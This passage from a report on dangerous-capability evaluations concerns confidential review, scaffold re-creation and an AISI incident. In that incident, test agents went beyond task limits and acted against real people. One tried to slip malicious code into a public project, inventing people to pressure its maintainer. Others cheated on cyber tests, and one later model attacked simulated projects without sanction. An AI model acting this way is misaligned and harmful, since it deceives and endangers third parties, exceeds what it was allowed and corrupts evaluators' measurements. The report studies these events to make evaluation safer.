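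The European Commission's code relies on confidential review. Developers give the AI Office their full report, through a secure channel if necessary, and may redact it only for national security. In most cases, they must also let qualified outsiders run their own evaluations. The scaffold can then be checked without being made public, but forecasters outside the review still can't see how good it was.

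Keeping a scaffold's code private may not prevent misuse if a description is published. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can re-create scaffolds this way, a detailed description could be almost as useful to an attacker as the code.

### The AISI incident

Evaluators who give a model an attacker's tools risk letting it cause harm during the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network.

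In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

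The agents had not broken out of their test environment, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI believes they acted this way to complete a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same. METR's guidelines treat faults in the set-up as a cause of scores that are too low. In this case, such a fault may also have encouraged harmful behaviour.

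The incident also made the results harder to interpret. One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them, so not all the runs were independent. A week before the incident, the UK AI Security Institute had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A permissive set-up may therefore raise a score both by bringing out the model's skill and by giving it shortcuts.

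AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of allowing it by default. In a later investigation of why Mythos 5 ignored its limits, AISI (2026) maintained that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

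These precautions can weaken the bound. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that real attackers usually have full internet access, so a test without it may be unrealistic. Internet access also changes what the test measures, because a model can look up a known software flaw instead of discovering it. If a model scores lower under AISI's new controls, evaluators will have to work out whether the controls removed a shortcut or a tool that attackers still have.

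Attackers are also willing to harm strangers, which evaluators can do only in a simulation. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody outside the test was at risk, but a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.
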